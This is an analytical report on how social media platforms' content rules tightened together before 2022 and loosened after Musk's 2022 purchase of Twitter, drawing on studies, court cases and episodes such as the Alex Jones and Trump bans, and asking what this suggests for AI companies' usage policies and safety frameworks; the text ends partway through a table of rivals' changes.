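# Content policy cascades on social media and what they suggest for AI providers

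## Content policies and how rivals can respond to a change

A content policy is a platform's written rules on what users may post. Every large social media service has one, usually under a title such as Community Standards (Facebook and Instagram) or Community Guidelines (YouTube). These policies cover matters like nudity, threats, hate speech, fraud and false claims about health or elections, and companies revise them often. When one company loosens a rule, its competitors can do the same, leave their own rules alone or tighten them. AI companies write rules for what their models will do, and they have the same options when a rival loosens its rules.

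### Who writes the rules and who applies them

Trust and safety refers both to the work of writing and enforcing a platform's rules and to the staff who do it. At Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, a Content Policy team in more than a dozen locations drafts the rules, according to Meta's *How we update the Community Standards*. An Integrity team estimates the effects of proposed changes and builds the technology to detect violations. A Global Operations team, which includes contractors and outsourcing firms, applies the rules and reports where they are unclear. Facebook's *Product Policy Forum Minutes* (2018) describe the regular meeting where staff present proposals. Staff first give a "heads up" that they are working on an issue, then return with data, options and a recommendation. Legal, communications and public policy staff attend. Public policy staff deal with governments, so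 they can raise political objections before a rule changes.

Platforms usually have longer internal guidelines for reviewers on how to apply the public rules. Facebook kept its guidelines private until April 2018, when it published them and let users appeal decisions on individual posts (Bickert 2018, *Publishing Our Internal Enforcement Guidelines and Expanding Our Appeals Process*).

Enforcement is what a platform does about posts that break its rules, starting with finding them. Automated filters do much of this. Some compare each upload with digital fingerprints of known forbidden images, and others use machine learning to score new text or video. Users also report posts. X (called Twitter until 2023) received 224 million user reports from January to June 2024, excluding spam, according to its *Global Transparency Report*. About two thirds were for abuse, harassment or hateful conduct.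 Human reviewers take the cases that software cannot settle. *SoK* (Singhal, Ling and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 14 platforms and over 200 research papers, found that Facebook and Twitter used large groups of contract workers for this, while Reddit relied on volunteers from its own communities.

The platform can then act in several ways short of deleting the post. Meta's *Taking action* lists removal, reduced distribution and added warnings or context, and notes that Meta often limits the spread of posts that do not quite break a rule. In its *Online Safety Report*, X describes its preference for reduced visibility as "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach". YouTube can leave a video up but stop running advertisements on it, so that its maker earns nothing from them. Singhal and colleagues call removal "hard" moderation and the milder measures "soft".

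Platforms' content policies differ a good deal. Singhal and colleagues found that all 14 platforms they studied banned certain categories of abuse but had no consensus on others. Brennan Schaffner, Arjun Bhagoji and colleagues read the policies of the 43 largest platforms that host users' posts. According to the University of Chicago, where they worked, the policies varied widely and seldom explained how companies enforced them.

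### Why American law leaves most of these choices to the company

Two bodies of US law protect a platform's decisions. One is Section 230 of the Communications Act, which Congress added in 1996. Brannon and Holmes (2024) explain in *Section 230*, a Congressional Research Service report, that a provider may not be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of what someone else posts. Courts have read that phrase to bar lawsuits over both leaving a post up and taking it down. A separate clause protects good-faith removal of "objectionable" material. Exceptions include federal criminal law, intellectual property and some sex trafficking claims, and Section 230 does not cover content that the company helped to develop.

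The other protection is the First Amendment, which limits how government may regulate speech. In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws restricting how large platforms could filter, rank or label posts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts because they had not worked out everything the laws covered. But the majority wrote that a platform choosing what appears in its main feed exercises editorial judgment, much as a newspaper does, and that Texas could not override that judgment to correct the balance of viewpoints. *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* (McBrien, 2024) argues that this protection is narrow. It covers platforms enforcing their own guidelines, and companies may struggle to extend it to other ways of arranging a feed. In June 2026, according to Techdirt's *Ccia stories*, a federal judge again found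 that the First Amendment protects moderation but sent the Florida case to trial.

Courts have recently exposed social media companies to more risk over how they design their products. Axios' *Meta, others lose appeal to drop thousands of social media addiction lawsuits* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $3 million to a young woman who blamed social media addiction for her depression. On 10 August a federal appeals court held that Section 230 is a defence against liability but gives no immunity from being sued, so thousands of similar suits can go forward. Platforms may still win these suits, but it will take them longer and they will spend more on legal costs.

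None of this determines where a company should draw its line on slurs, vaccine rumours or consensual pornography. An American platform can loosen or tighten its rules on those subjects largely as it likes, which is why competitors' behaviour might matter.

### The rule, the enforcement and what users see

A platform's "policy" covers at least three things: the written rule, its enforcement, and the outcome, meaning what users see. Each can change while the others stay roughly the same, but news reports often treat them as one.

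In June 2024, X replaced its policies on sensitive media and violent speech with new ones on adult content and violent content. Its safety account said that "what we enforce against hasn't changed" (Rappler, 2024). Confino (2024), in *Elon Musk turned Twitter into X—now he's turning X into XXX*, describes the earlier position as a grey area in which the platform neither allowed nor banned pornography. The new text formally allowed it if it was consensual and labelled. Anyone comparing the two texts would conclude that X loosened its rules that month, though pornography had been on the site for years.

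YouTube loosened its enforcement without changing its public rules. The Star's *YouTube loosens rules guiding the moderation of videos* (2025), a reprint of New York Times reporting, describes training material from December 2024. Until then, moderators removed a video of public interest if a quarter of it broke the rules. From 18 December, such a video could stay up with as much as half of it breaking the rules. "Public interest" included discussion of elections, race, gender, abortion and immigration. YouTube did not announce the change, which came to light about six months later. In the first three months of 2025, YouTube removed 192,586 videos for hate and abuse, 22% more than a year earlier. This increase does not show that the looser guidance had no effect. Removal totals are a poor measure of strictness because they would also rise with more uploads, more hateful videos or more accurate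 filters.

Racist posts on Twitter rose sharply in October 2022 even though the written rules had not changed. Elon Musk completed his purchase on 27 October, and within a day posts containing one racist slur peaked at more than 2,300 an hour, according to data in Michigan Public's *Elon Musk said Twitter wouldn't become a 'hellscape.' It's already changing* (2022). Users of the message board 4chan had urged one another to post slurs, apparently assuming that a new owner meant new rules. Yoel Roth, then the company's head of safety, wrote that "Twitter's policies haven't changed" and that the company was banning the accounts involved. He attributed more than 50,000 of the tweets to 300 accounts. The claim that enforcement held steady depends on Roth's word, and Musk had just dismissed the top executives.

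A company can also tighten some rules and loosen others. HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, found that X had widened its ban on threats, which once covered only serious physical harm, while reducing other protections. It is therefore safer to ask whether a company loosened a particular rule than whether its policies became looser overall.

### Convergence, races and cascades

Convergence means that rules at different firms become more alike, whether stricter or looser, and divergence means that they become less alike. Both terms describe a result, whatever its cause. The first mover is the firm that changes a rule before its competitors.

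A policy cascade is a series of similar rule changes in which each firm's change makes the next firm's more likely. It can lead to stricter rules as easily as looser ones. A race downward is a cascade in which each firm loosens its rules because a competitor has. What looks like either pattern may instead have a shared cause, an outside pressure that moves several firms at once without any of them copying another. Copyright is an example. Schaffner and colleagues found that platforms rarely state how they enforce their rules except on copyright, where a single federal statute sets the procedure, so the companies need not have imitated each other.

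Political scientists met the same problem when they asked why countries adopt similar laws. In *Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence*, Holzinger and Knill distinguish five causes: imposition by a stronger party, harmonisation through international agreements, competition between regulators, communication across borders, and independent problem-solving, in which governments facing the same problem separately reach the same answer. Competition between regulators is the closest of these to a race downward, and independent problem-solving is one form of shared cause. Knill (2005) adds that the direction of convergence is a separate question, since policies can meet at the "regulatory top or bottom". The classification fits firms well enough, though they are not states. For example, an app store that threatens to drop a platform over its rules is a case of imposition.

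Commentators do not always distinguish companies reacting to a rival from companies responding to the same incentives or pressures. After Meta ended its fact-checking programme and YouTube's new guidance became known, Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, told the New York Times that "a rapid race to the bottom" was under way. He argued that looser rules cut the cost of moderation and keep more content online to attract users. A company would have both reasons to loosen its rules even if no rival had done so. The article also describes Republican pressure on the whole industry, which is a shared cause. Ahmed may be right about a race, but his reasons do not establish one.

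### The same dates under two explanations

The order in which platforms change their policies is weak evidence that one influenced another. Suppose three video platforms, Alder, Birch and Cedar, all ban the claim that a past election was stolen. Alder drops its ban on 12 January, Birch on 2 March and Cedar on 30 March.

| Date | Change | If the firms copied | If there was a shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
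| 15 December | None | Nothing relevant happens | A senator privately threatens all three firms with an inquiry into their election rules |
| 12 January | Alder drops its ban | Alder's owner dislikes the rule | Alder, a small firm, needs four weeks to change a rule |
| 2 March | Birch drops its ban | Birch is losing popular video makers to Alder | Birch needs eleven weeks |
| 30 March | Cedar drops its ban | Cedar is now the only strict platform and fears the same loss | Cedar, with the most committees, needs fifteen weeks |

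Copying and a shared cause would both produce the same three dates, so the dates alone can't show which explanation is right. If Alder had kept its ban, Birch and Cedar would have kept theirs under copying, but under a shared cause they would have dropped them on the same days anyway.

Copying and a shared cause could both be at work, which is perhaps more realistic than either one alone. The senator's threat might make all three firms want to loosen their policies, while each is afraid of being the first to take the criticism. Once Alder moves, the others can follow with less risk. In that case, neither the threat nor Alder's example would have been enough by itself, and the question is how much each contributed. Separating copying from a shared cause takes another kind of evidence, such as the behavior of a firm that faced the rival's move but not the outside pressure.

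Dates can also mislead when a platform changes its enforcement before its written policy. If Birch had stopped enforcing its ban in November and only revised the text in March, the written record would make it look like a follower when it had moved first. YouTube's unannounced change shows that this is a practical concern.

### A short chronology, 2015 to 2026

- 2015: Reddit and Twitter ban intimate images posted without the subject's consent.
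- 2017: Large advertisers withdraw from YouTube after their advertisements run beside extremist videos.
- 2018: Facebook publishes its enforcement guidelines. Apple, Facebook, YouTube and Spotify remove material by the conspiracy broadcaster Alex Jones in August, and Twitter bans him in September. Tumblr bans adult content in December.
- 2020: Platforms introduce rules against false claims about Covid-19. Advertisers boycott Facebook in July.
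- 2021: Twitter, Facebook and YouTube suspend Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol. OnlyFans, a subscription site, announces a ban on sexually explicit material and abandons it within a week.
- 2022: Musk buys Twitter.
- 2023: YouTube drops some of its Covid-19 rules and stops removing false claims about the 2020 US election.
- 2024: OpenAI removes an explicit ban on military use from its rules for customers. X formally allows adult content. The Supreme Court decides *Moody*. YouTube tells moderators to leave more videos up.
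- 2025: Meta ends its fact-checking programme in the United States. Google drops a pledge not to build AI for weapons. OpenAI adds a competitor clause, a passage that ties its safeguards to what its rivals do, to its plan for severe risks.
- 2026: A jury finds Meta and YouTube negligent, and an appeals court lets thousands of similar suits proceed.

When one AI company loosens its rules, a rival could respond by relaxing any of three kinds of document. A usage policy sets out what customers may use a company's models for, a behaviour policy sets out what the models will and will not do, and a safety framework is a published plan for handling the most severe risks. How social media companies have responded to rivals' changes is a guide to what AI companies would do only to the extent that the same forces act on both industries: users who can leave, advertisers, app stores, payment companies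 and governments.

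## How platforms tightened their rules together before 2022

From about 2010 to 2021, the large social media platforms mostly expanded their content policies. Several times, they acted against the same person or kind of post within days of one another. The most detailed measurements cover hate speech, which broadly means attacks on people because of their race, religion, sex or a similar trait.

### Eight platforms' hate speech rules

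*Scope Creep* (Mchangama, Fanlo and Alkiviadou, 2023) traces the rules of Facebook, Instagram, Reddit, Snapchat, TikTok, Tumblr, Twitter and YouTube from each platform's founding to March 2023. Justitia, a Danish think tank that promotes free expression, published it, and all three researchers think the rules have become too broad.

They found most of the old rules in the Wayback Machine, which saves copies of web pages at intervals, so some of their dates may be wrong by up to a year. They counted a rule if it used the word "hate" or "hatred" about speech, or if it banned threats, attacks, slurs or similar content aimed at people because of their identity. They did not count general bans on offensive posts. For each rule, they recorded what it covered and how many "protected characteristics", such as race or disability, it listed. The counts cover only written rules, not enforcement.

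The average policy listed fewer than five protected characteristics before 2011, eight by 2017 and twelve by 2020. Some platforms had added caste, pregnancy or veteran status. Platforms also banned more kinds of content. The table shows how many of the eight platforms banned each kind, calculated from the percentages that Mchangama and colleagues report.

| Banned under hate speech rules | 2014 | 2018 | 2023 |
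|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech in general | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Threats of violence or incitement to it | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Statements that a group is inferior | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Dehumanising language | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Slurs | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Denying or mocking historical atrocities, or praising those responsible | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Conspiracy theories about a group | 0 | 0 | 2 |

As the eight platforms tightened their rules between 2014 and 2023, the rules became less alike on most kinds of content. In 2014 none of the platforms banned slurs by name, so no two differed on that point. In 2023 four did and four did not, so 16 of the 28 possible pairs differed. The same count for all 15 kinds of content that Mchangama and colleagues list shows more disagreement in 2023 than in 2014 on twelve of them and less on only two, hate speech in general and threats of violence. The platforms therefore converged on those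 two core areas and diverged on much of what they added. Some of the divergence may be a matter of wording, since a platform that bans "attacks" on a group may remove slurs under that heading.

Mchangama and colleagues do not claim to know why the rules grew. NetzDG, a 2017 German law, required platforms to take down hate speech, but the rules expanded both before and after 2018, with no sudden joint change. Their best hint of copying comes from Twitter and Reddit, which wrote their first hate speech bans after 2015. Those bans protected far more characteristics than the first bans of platforms that had acted earlier, and Mchangama and colleagues suggest that the two companies may have modeled them on existing policies. It seems less likely that both had always held a broad view of hate speech, because each had gone more than a decade without a ban and had publicly defended positions closer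 to the First Amendment. Even if they did copy, that would not explain why they decided to adopt bans at all.

### Why other comparisons find wide variation

Researchers who compare many platforms at a single date usually stress the differences. *Community Guidelines Make this the Best Party on the Internet* (Schaffner, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2024) examines 8,514 pages of policy text collected from 43 platforms between May and July 2023. All 43 addressed copyright, harmful speech and misleading content, but only 21 defined any of the content they moderated. Only 17 covered every element the researchers looked for, including reasons, criteria, detection, penalties and appeals. Some of this "immense variation" comes from the sample, which includes Amazon, Wikipedia, Booking.com and Pornhub. Booking.com, for example, needs a detailed hate speech policy less than Facebook does.

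Nearly all platforms have some rules. Of the 67 platforms in *Social Media, Content Moderation, and Technology* (2021), 65 removed at least some users' posts. A platform's size seems to matter more for how much it writes down than for whether it has rules. For *Written for Lawyers or Users?*, Nahrgang, Weidmann and colleagues (2025) collected the policies of 132 platforms in a dataset called COMPARE and measured the complexity of 89 sets of guidelines. The largest platforms were the most likely to publish guidelines, and theirs tended to be the longest and most complex. Guidelines also seemed to get longer with new regulation. The steady growth described in *Scope Creep* may therefore be specific to large companies, which regulators and journalists watch most closely.

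The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, compared the rules of 13 social media and messaging platforms as of 22 February 2021. Nearly every platform banned spam, and most had explicit rules on terrorism. There was also broad agreement on contraband, copyright, violent threats and impersonation. Carnegie's explanation is that most societies condemn these activities and many outlaw them. The rules differed on false information and hate speech, which are more contested. Pinterest and TikTok had fairly broad bans on misinformation, while Facebook, Twitter and YouTube banned false claims only in special cases, such as when they might lead to violence or disrupt an election.

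This fits the pattern in *Scope Creep*. Platforms came to agree on threats of violence, which most legal systems punish, but stayed divided over stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which most do not. As with copyright, laws and widely shared norms can explain much of the agreement without platforms copying each other. Carnegie's researchers note that platforms' rules can also shape what a society accepts.

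Comparisons of platform policies go out of date quickly. Between September 2020 and February 2021, eight of the 13 platforms Carnegie studied changed their standards, and Facebook updated 21 of its 27 policies at least once. Twitter cut its policy text by about 16 percent in those months while acting against more accounts, so the length of a policy is a poor guide to how strict it is.

### Alex Jones, August 2018

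The order in which companies moved is easier to see in single cases than in averages. Alex Jones ran Infowars, an American broadcaster and website that spread conspiracy theories, including the claim that the 2012 Sandy Hook school shooting was a hoax. In July 2018, YouTube and Facebook both penalised him without removing him.

On 5 August 2018 Apple dropped five of the six podcasts from Alex Jones's Infowars from its directory. The next day Facebook took down four of Jones's pages, saying they glorified violence and used dehumanising language about transgender people, Muslims and immigrants. YouTube closed his channel and Spotify removed his podcast the same day. Twitter did not act at first, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said on 7 August that Jones had not broken its rules. A week later Twitter restricted Jones's account for seven days. On 6 September it banned him permanently for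 abusive behaviour, the day after he filmed himself berating a CNN reporter in Washington.

Douek (2020) writes in *The Rise of Content Cartels* that the other platforms "fell like dominoes" after Apple, and doubts that so many companies reached the same conclusion at once by coincidence. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, made his decision at 3 a.m. in a hotel room after he heard about Apple's move, which is unusually direct evidence that one company's action prompted another's. It is still a poor example of competition, because Apple did not run a social network and Facebook was in no danger of losing users to Apple's podcast directory. Apple's move made it easier for Facebook to act because Facebook would no longer face the criticism alone.

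The companies removed Jones under rules they already had, so a study of policy text would miss the episode.

### Holocaust denial, October 2020

Facebook changed its written rules on Holocaust denial after publicly refusing to, and after YouTube had changed its own. In July 2018 Zuckerberg told an interviewer that he found denial deeply offensive but did not think Facebook should remove it, since people could be sincerely mistaken. In June 2019 YouTube banned videos denying that well-documented violent events, including the Holocaust, took place.

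Facebook announced its own ban on Holocaust denial on 12 October 2020, three months after an advertising boycott over hate speech. It cited rising antisemitism and a survey in which almost a quarter of American adults under 40 said the Holocaust was a myth or exaggerated, or that they were not sure. Zuckerberg wrote that his thinking had changed. Two days later, Twitter said it would remove posts denying the Holocaust under its hateful conduct policy.

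Twitter followed Facebook by two days, which could reflect a cascade, but a shared cause is at least as plausible, since antisemitic violence and pressure from campaigners affected Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. YouTube's ban came 16 months before Facebook's, so if its example influenced Facebook, it took a long time to do so. Facebook's announcement may mainly have determined when Twitter spoke, because reporters would have asked Twitter for its position that week.

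The companies had no single legal standard to adopt. According to Mchangama and colleagues, the European Court of Human Rights routinely denies protection to Holocaust denial, while the United Nations Human Rights Committee said in 2011 that laws punishing opinions about historical facts violate freedom of expression. Platforms with users worldwide moved towards the European position.

Enforcement lagged behind the written rules. In the summer of 2021 the Center for Countering Digital Hate examined how social media companies handled anti-Jewish posts, including Holocaust denial, that users reported over six weeks. The companies took no action on more than 80 percent of them, according to Common Dreams' *Social Media Platforms Are a 'Safe Space' for Anti-Jewish Hate* (2021). The figure doesn't cover posts that automated filters caught before anyone reported them, but it suggests that the new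 rules had not made Holocaust denial rare.

### Donald Trump, January 2021

On 6 January 2021, supporters of President Trump stormed the US Capitol. Trump posted a video telling them to go home and repeating false claims of election fraud. Twitter locked his account for 12 hours and told him to delete three tweets for "severe violations of our Civic Integrity policy", according to Clayton, Kelion and Molloy (2021), in *Facebook blocks Trump 'until transition complete'*. Twitter warned that further violations could bring a permanent suspension. Facebook removed the video and, that evening, blocked him from posting for 24 hours, a move The Washington Times (2021) described as coming "on the heels" of Twitter's. Facebook said it had found two policy violations, and Zuckerberg called the situation an "emergency" in a memo described in Axios' *Facebook bans Trump from posting for 24 hours* (2021).

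Facebook then went further than Twitter. On the morning of 7 January it extended its block on Trump indefinitely, for at least two weeks, because the risks of letting him continue were "simply too great" (Rosen and Bickert, 2021, *Our Response to the Violence in Washington*). Twitter went further still on 8 January and banned him permanently, citing "the risk of further incitement of violence". It had been under growing pressure to do more, according to Arbel (2021), in *Twitter permanently bans Donald Trump due to risk of inciting violence*.

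YouTube waited until 12 January to act against Donald Trump's channel. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) called YouTube the final holdout of the major networks. It removed newly uploaded material, turned off comments indefinitely, and gave the channel a first strike, which stopped uploads for at least seven days. A second strike within 90 days would have brought a two-week suspension, and a third would have ended the channel. Snapchat had announced a permanent ban by 13 January (SiliconANGLE, *YouTube suspends Trump's channel, Snapchat hands down a permanent ban*, 2021).

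Facebook took months to settle Trump's penalty. It referred the case to the Oversight Board, which it had set up to review its decisions. On 5 May the board upheld the suspension but called its open-ended length an "indeterminate and standardless penalty", according to Meta's *Case on former President Trump's suspension from Facebook*. On 4 June Facebook set the term at two years, and Ortutay (2021) reports that it also planned to end an automatic exemption for politicians.

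The attack on the Capitol is as clear a shared cause as any in this history, and each company could cite posts on its own service. The speed of the escalation suggests that they were also watching each other. Facebook extended its one-day block of Trump indefinitely overnight, and Twitter banned him permanently the next day. Yet their penalties differed. Twitter and Snapchat banned him for good, Facebook suspended him for two years, and YouTube, at least formally, treated his channel as having one strike.

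TheWrap reports Dorsey's later comment that companies "were emboldened by the actions of others", but this is weak evidence that social networks copied one another. The longer passage in Gizmodo shows that he was discussing the infrastructure companies that had just dropped Parler, a social network popular with Trump's supporters.

### Whether Twitter usually led

Fast Company Middle East's *Elon Musk's Twitter will create a toxic ripple effect across social media* argues that, before Musk bought it, Twitter was usually the first platform to act. Twitter moved against accounts promoting QAnon, a conspiracy theory, in July 2020, and Facebook and then YouTube followed. Twitter was also the first to add fact-checking labels to Trump's posts, and it introduced labels and strikes for false claims about Covid-19 vaccines weeks before Facebook announced a similar system. The article argues that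 by going first, Twitter pressed larger companies to act and gave them "critical political cover".

The cases above only partly support this. Twitter was the last large platform to remove Jones, and YouTube was well ahead of it on Holocaust denial. In January 2021, Twitter and Facebook took turns leading. Which platform led seems to have depended on the subject.

A company could also gain credit by being stricter than a rival. Douek's example is a manipulated video that made Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, appear drunk. Facebook left it up and drew sustained criticism, while YouTube quickly took it down and won public praise. Facebook's refusal to act had made removal more attractive to YouTube, which is the reverse of a cascade.

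### Shared databases of forbidden files

Platforms also built common tools that made their enforcement more alike. The oldest is PhotoDNA, which the researcher Hany Farid and Microsoft developed in 2009 to detect known images of child sexual abuse. It produces digital fingerprints, or hashes, that filters use to recognise the images. Nonprofit organisations such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain keep databases of these hashes. Once an image's hash is in a database, every participating platform can block copies without anyone having to look at the image again. Facebook adopted PhotoDNA in 2010, Twitter in 2011 and Google in 2016.

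This arrangement drew little opposition because almost everyone agrees that the material is harmful and on which material counts. It still produced errors. In 2008 the Internet Watch Foundation added the cover of an album by the rock band Scorpions to its blocklist. British internet providers blocked the Wikipedia page showing it, and most British users temporarily could not edit Wikipedia.

Companies at first resisted a similar database for terrorist material. Douek describes executives in 2016 who worried that nobody agreed on a definition of terrorist speech. One feared that governments would "all come knocking" once a central database existed. But after attacks in Paris and Brussels, European legislators threatened legislation if the industry did not adopt "voluntary" measures, and by the end of 2016 the companies had announced a database. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism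 (GIFCT), the industry body that runs it, announced its first meeting in July 2017. In March 2019 a gunman in Christchurch, New Zealand, livestreamed his attack on worshippers at two mosques. Afterwards, GIFCT members added more than 800 hashes to the database and set up a channel to contact one another during a crisis.

Members do not have to remove files that match the database, and each company can check a match against its own rules, but small companies seldom have time to do so. Two platforms with different written rules on terrorism can therefore end up removing the same files. In the terms Holzinger and Knill use for states, this is harmonisation, with some imposition because governments had threatened to legislate.

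### Content cartels and the needs of small platforms

Douek calls these arrangements "content cartels", meaning that platforms work together to remove content or people without adequate oversight. One of her concerns is that they spread to categories that are progressively harder to define. Platforms first cooperated on child abuse images, then on terrorist material, and then began to share information on foreign influence campaigns. By 2020 politicians and researchers were proposing similar cooperation on hate speech and deepfakes, which are synthetic video or audio of real people.

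She also objects that outsiders cannot see what the GIFCT database contains or which company added a given file. A mistaken entry can remove a post from many services at once, and the person who posted it has no obvious place to appeal. Large companies and governments in effect set the standard for small ones. Joint announcements can also give a decision more authority than it deserves. In 2019 Facebook, Twitter and Google each removed accounts that they linked to a Chinese campaign against protesters in Hong Kong. Twitter, the only one to release its data, turned out to have removed innocent accounts. Uniform results can also make it look as if several companies judged a question separately when they all applied one decision.

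The main defence of this cooperation is that small platforms can't moderate content alone. YouTube spent more than $100 million on its system for detecting copyright violations, far more than a start-up could afford. JustPaste.it, a site for sharing text and images run by a young man in Poland on his own, became a favourite of people spreading Islamic State propaganda. He could not read the Arabic posts, and one option was to remove everything in Arabic. Joining GIFCT gave him a more selective option. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, argues that nobody can expect every company to build such tools from scratch. David Kaye, then the UN's expert on freedom of expression, wanted the largest companies to share theirs as open source.

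A platform that acts alone may also just send banned users to a company less able to deal with them. When the messaging service Telegram expelled Islamic State accounts, the users moved to a smaller service, Riot, and when Riot acted, they moved to TamTam, which was smaller still.

Douek accepts much of this and disagrees with the advocates of sharing mostly about scope and supervision. She would allow shared tools where the material is illegal, fairly easy to define and too expensive for small firms to detect, provided that outsiders can audit the database and a user's single appeal covers all members. For lawful but disputed speech, such as Jones's broadcasts, she wants each company to decide for itself and defend the decision in public. Terrorist propaganda falls between the two, because journalists and human rights groups also have reasons to post it. YouTube has deleted more than a hundred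 thousand videos belonging to the Syrian Archive, a group that preserves evidence of abuses in Syria. If YouTube had added those files to a shared database, other members might have removed them as well.

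## Twitter's loosening after 2022 and which rivals followed

After Elon Musk bought Twitter on 27 October 2022, the company cut most of the people who reviewed posts, restored accounts it had banned and dropped several rules. Meta and YouTube loosened some of the same rules over the next three years. Other companies kept their rules or tightened them, and some bans remained on every platform.

### What Musk changed

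Musk started with the staff. Vijaya Gadde, Twitter's head of legal and policy, lost access to her company email within hours of the deal closing, according to Anchorage Daily News (2022). Roth, then head of safety, was soon meeting Musk's team about layoffs while his own team dealt with Brazil's presidential election. The main changes followed quickly:

- 4 November 2022: Twitter lays off about half its workforce.
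- 12 and 13 November 2022: Outsourced moderators learn that they have lost their jobs.
- 19 November 2022: Twitter restores Donald Trump's account. In the same month it restores Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican congresswoman whom it had suspended over false claims about Covid-19.
- 23 November 2022: Twitter stops enforcing its rule against misleading claims about Covid-19.
- 12 December 2022: Twitter dissolves its Trust and Safety Council, a group of outside advisers.
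- April 2023: Twitter deletes the part of its hateful conduct policy that protected transgender people from deliberate misgendering and from the use of their former names.
- December 2023: X restores Alex Jones, whom Twitter had banned in 2018.

Estimates of the staff cuts vary because they count different people, so they can all be right. Fortune (2022) reported Roth's statement that the first layoffs removed 15 percent of full-time trust and safety staff, and an estimate by Casey Newton of the technology newsletter Platformer that Twitter dropped about 4,400 of its 5,500 contractors. *Content Moderation Futures* (2025), a paper on the trust and safety profession, puts the loss at nearly a third of the team. Fortune (2024) reports estimates that Musk had cut 80 percent of trust and safety engineers. Contractors did much of the daily review of posts, so Twitter could keep most of its policy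 staff and still lose most of its capacity to apply the policy.

The cuts continued on a smaller scale. PolitiFact reports that at least a dozen more trust and safety employees lost their jobs in January 2023, and Techdirt's *It Feels Like The Only Reason ExTwitter Still Has A Trust And* describes another small layoff that September. X came to rely heavily on Community Notes, which lets approved users attach corrections to posts. A former safety employee told Fortune that it should be only one of several tools. In early 2024, explicit AI-generated images of the singer Taylor Swift circulated on X for 17 hours before the company blocked searches for her name.

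*Content Moderation Futures* reports that Twitter restored more than 6,000 accounts. Eirliani Abdul Rahman, one of the departing advisers, said in December 2022 that "the platform isn't safe any more", according to Fortune (2022).

Much of this loosening happened without changes to the written rules. A July 2023 PolitiFact comparison of four platforms found that Twitter's election guidelines had not changed since the previous August, although the company had far fewer people to apply them. X also became stricter on one point and now treats "cisgender", a word for people who are not transgender, as a slur.

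### Hate speech on the site before and after

*X under Musk's leadership* (Hickey, Fessler and colleagues, 2025) measured English-language hate speech on the site from January 2022 to 9 June 2023. The researchers collected posts containing words from a list of slurs during five random five-minute intervals each day. Some of these posts are harmless, for instance when someone quotes a slur to object to it, so the researchers used Perspective, a Google tool that scores text for rudeness, to discard posts that scored low on toxicity or high on sexual content. Of 100 random posts they checked by hand before filtering, 44 were clearly hateful. After filtering, 91 of 100 were. They also collected ordinary posts containing "thing", "any" or "tell" to see whether any rise in hate speech only reflected more posting overall.

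The table gives the estimated weekly averages. The percentages are calculated from those averages.

| Weekly average | Before the purchase | After it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 2,179 | 3,246 | +49% |
| Ordinary posts | 17.0 million | 18.4 million | +8% |
| Likes on hateful posts | 4,158 | 7,066 | +70% |
| Likes on ordinary posts | 64.0 million | 84.6 million | +32% |
| Posts with a transphobic slur | 115 | 418 | +263% |
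| Posts with a homophobic slur | 1,310 | 1,737 | +33% |
| Posts with a racist slur | 579 | 822 | +42% |

Hateful posts increased about six times as fast as ordinary ones. The comparison of likes is less reliable, because the paper gives the rise in likes on ordinary posts as 24 percent in one passage and 4 percent in another, and its averages imply 32 percent. Average likes per hateful post rose only from 2.4 to 2.7, so most of the extra likes on hateful posts came from there being more of them.

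Musk claimed in December 2022 that people were seeing less hate speech. The researchers could not test this directly because they had no view counts from before he bought Twitter. They used likes as a substitute, since likes and views had a fairly strong correlation of 0.61 in posts from 2023. Measured this way, hate speech became more visible.

The cause of the rise is much harder to identify. Hateful posts began to increase shortly before Musk took over, perhaps because users expected looser moderation. A US midterm election followed within two weeks of the takeover. The largest spike came in April 2023, when conservatives boycotted Bud Light beer over an advertisement featuring Dylan Mulvaney, a transgender woman. Twitter deleted its protections for transgender people in the same month, so the effects of the rule change and the boycott can't be separated. Even without the worst week, the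 rise is 44 percent. Hickey and colleagues say they cannot attribute the increase to any policy.

The sample is also small, at about 3,000 hateful posts. It covers only English, which accounts for 31 percent of posts on X, and misses coded language that avoids slurs. Researchers lost free access to Twitter's data during the study, which reduced the sample of ordinary posts in 2023.

Shorter studies found larger jumps. *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (2023), by some of the same researchers, looked at users who posted hateful tweets in October and November 2022 and found that the share of hate speech in their posts quadrupled immediately after the purchase. That result applies only to a hostile minority during the weeks when it was most excited. *X-posing Free Speech* (2024), which tracked 32 ethnic slurs, also covered only one month before and one month after the purchase.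 Hickey and colleagues' finding is more useful here because it shows a smaller increase that lasted at least seven months.

Twitter enforced its hate speech rules poorly even before Musk bought it. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, used a copy of every public tweet from 21 September 2022, five weeks before the sale. Native speakers of eight languages labelled 540,000 of them according to Twitter's own policy. The researchers estimated that users posted about 225,000 hateful tweets in those languages that day. This is far more than the weekly totals in the table, so the table can be used to track changes in hate speech but not to count all of it on the site.

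Five months later, 80 percent of the hateful tweets were still online. Twitter had removed the violent ones no more often than the rest, but it had removed scams and adult content far more often. Musk ran the company for most of those five months, so the result reflects both his management and the previous one. But Tonneau and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that only 3.6 percent of hateful English tweets from 2020 had disappeared after a month, and leaked documents suggesting that Facebook removed about 5 percent of hateful content in 2021. When a platform removes so little of what it forbids, cutting its reviewers may have more effect than deleting a sentence from its policy.

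### What rivals loosened

The table lists the main changes that resembled Twitter's. It begins before Musk took over because Twitter's previous management had already stopped acting on one kind of false claim.

| Date | Company | Change | What moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Twitter, before Musk | Stops acting against false claims about the 2020 US election, which it confirms in January 2022 | Enforcement |
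| November 2022 onwards | Meta, Google, Microsoft | Lay off staff, including trust and safety workers | Staff |
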